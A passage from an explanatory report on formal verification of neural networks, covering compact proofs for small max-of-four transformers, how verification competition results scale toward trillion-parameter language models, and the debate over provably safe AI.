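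The study used 151 one-layer transformers trained to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. A proof had to establish a lower limit on a model's accuracy across all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible sequences, rather than its robustness around one input. The models turned out to use a simple method, attending exponentially more to larger numbers and then copying whatever they attend to.

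Running every sequence gives the exact accuracy but takes the most computation. A shorter proof uses the structure of attention to check only sequences with at most three different numbers, because getting the relevant ones right guarantees the right answer on the mixed sequences too. Even shorter proofs rely on more of the explanation, for example that the attention paid to a number hardly depends on which number comes last.

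| Proof | Operations | Average proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 2^47 | 99.92% |
| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | 2^25 | 95.31% |
| Use the full explanation | 2^21 | 70.2% |
| The same, without a technique for combining bounds | 2^21 | 34.9% |

Cutting the computation from 2^47 to 2^25 operations, a factor of about four million, lowers the proven accuracy by less than five percentage points. Cutting the computation by a further factor of 16 lowers the proven accuracy by another 25 points. With the full explanation, nearly 30% of sequences are answered correctly but not proven correct, which is comparable to an undecided share.

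The technique missing from the last row deals with a problem familiar from interval bounds. Suppose one part of a score contributes 10y and another contributes −9y + z, where y is 0 or 1 and z lies between 0 and 0.1. Their sum is y + z, so its minimum is 0. Bounding the parts separately gives 0 and −9, for a total of −9, which is too low because the first minimum occurs at y = 0 and the second at y = 1. Checking every combination of variables would avoid this but make the proof long again. Gross and colleagues instead move the second part's average over z into the first part before bounding them, which gives the correct minimum in this example.

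The proof saves more computation as the vocabulary grows. With 32,000 possible tokens instead of 64, and still four positions, the formulas imply about 4 × 10^27 operations for running every sequence and 4 × 10^15 for the proof with three different numbers. At 30 trillion operations a second, the first would take millions of years and the second a few minutes. This calculation assumes a one-layer model that solves the same task in the same way, so it shows how a proof can scale but doesn't establish what anyone could prove about a language model.

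The main obstacle is what Gross and colleagues call structureless noise. An explanation leaves small errors, and a sound proof has to assume they combine in the worst possible way. A hundred independent errors of 0.01, each equally likely to be positive or negative, typically add up to about 0.1, but the worst case is 1. With 10,000 errors, the typical total is about 1 and the worst case is 100. In the transformers, simplifying each of several matrices in turn gave a worst-case error orders of magnitude above the real one, and the resulting accuracy bound was trivial. If larger networks contain more of this noise, proofs will get looser even when the explanation captures nearly everything the network does.

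Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case guarantees with estimates for the typical case. That might scale better, but a method that assumes errors usually cancel would no longer be a sound verifier. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) lists Wu and colleagues (2024) and Jaburi and colleagues (2025) among later work on compact proofs. It treats compact proofs mainly as a way to test explanations, in which a more faithful explanation should yield a tighter bound from a shorter proof.

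### From 138 million parameters to a trillion

The most optimistic evidence about scale comes from the competition's early years. Brix and colleagues report that the largest network grew from 855,600 parameters in 2020 to 42 million in 2021 and 138 million in 2022, while the greatest depth rose from 8 layers to 27. They describe this growth as both a driver and an example of progress. But the 138-million-parameter network, VGGNet16, was still the largest in 2026.

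Growth in the networks people submit is also different from growth in what verifiers can prove. Brix and colleagues list remaining challenges that match all three explanations. Small networks can be intractable if they were trained with little regularisation. The computation needed for branch and bound rises exponentially with the number of successive splits a proof requires. Verifiers also need more memory-efficient implementations to handle large networks whose inputs can all change.

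Konstantin Kaulen is more pessimistic in the 2026 competition report. He writes that complete verification is becoming a major computational bottleneck for certified training, because better networks are of limited use if nobody can establish their guarantees in a reasonable time. In his test of six certified networks, 2,994 cases timed out after a total of 832 hours. On TinyImageNet, widening the network raised the share of timeouts from 2.36% to 4.01%. He trained all six networks to be verified, so unsuitable training can't be the whole explanation. Widening doesn't always raise the share, however, since it did not do so for the CIFAR-10 pair at the larger radius.

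Mistral Large 4, a current language model, has about 1.05 trillion parameters, roughly 7,600 times as many as VGGNet16. At two bytes each, its weights would fill the memory of 88 of the 24-gigabyte graphics processors that most competitors used, before a verifier computed any bounds.

Extrapolating the competition results to 1.05 trillion parameters would give a nearly meaningless unknown rate, because the estimate depends heavily on which benchmarks are used. For α,β-CROWN, a line from safeNLP (4,000 parameters, 0% unknown) to the larger CIFAR-100 network (3.8 million, 20%) rises by 6.7 percentage points for every tenfold increase in size and reaches about 57% at 1.05 trillion parameters. A line from the larger ViT network (76,000, 38.5%) to VGGNet16 (138 million, 0%) falls to −46% at the same size. Fitting a curve to all the benchmarks would hide this disagreement without resolving it,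 because the benchmarks differ in their properties, radii, time limits, training and selection of instances as well as in size.

A more careful experiment could hold those things fixed and vary only the size of the network. It would still need a property that applies to both an image classifier and a language model. A classifier's set Y of acceptable outputs is easy to define exactly, but nobody has a comparable definition of a safe answer to an arbitrary request. A developer could train a second network to judge answers and define Y as whatever it accepts, but Y would then include any unsafe answers the judge mistakenly accepts, and a proof would not rule them out. The input set X is also hard to define, because a box around embeddings may miss a reworded request, as with safeNLP. A language model also feeds each token it produces back into its input, so a property of a 500-token answer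 involves 500 successive runs of the network.

An unknown rate is the share of stated questions that a verifier leaves undecided. No curve can predict that rate for a language model until someone states the questions formally.

### The debate over scalable guarantees

Some researchers argue that strong guarantees could still extend to very capable AI systems. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes combining a mathematical model of how a system affects the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a proof others can audit. *Provably Safe Systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) argues that advanced AI will soon make such proofs feasible by automating formal verification and mechanistic interpretability.

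Their case is strongest where finding a proof is much harder than checking it. A small, trusted program can check a proof from an untrusted source, so it wouldn't matter if an AI system proposed a thousand wrong proofs before a correct one. Verifiers are moving in this direction. Ladner and colleagues describe a longer-term goal of requiring tools to output a proof whenever they report a property as verified. Developers could also leave the largest model unverified and require a smaller, verified program to approve its actions, which would make the unknown rate on the large model matter much less.

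Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that proofs concern symbols and rules, not the physical world where the dangers people worry about would arise. Biology and chemistry have no complete set of rules for deducing what will happen, and even with such rules a verifier would need accurate data about the starting conditions. For instance, proving that a system will never help to make a harmful molecule would require a model of which molecules harm people. If that model is wrong, the system could be dangerous despite a valid proof.

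This objection would hold even if verifiers left no cases undecided. It is weaker where engineers already write their requirements as equations, as in the power-grid benchmark, and stronger where a system gives open-ended advice. The complexity results are a separate problem for the optimistic argument, since a checker is little help if the shortest proof is too long to write down.

Advocates can reply that they don't need a short proof for every network. Developers choose what to build, so one capable system with a short proof would be enough. The interval theorems show that easily certified networks exist for any continuous function, and certified training finds some of them at small sizes, though with some loss of accuracy. So far nobody has built such a network that approaches the size and abilities of a current language model.
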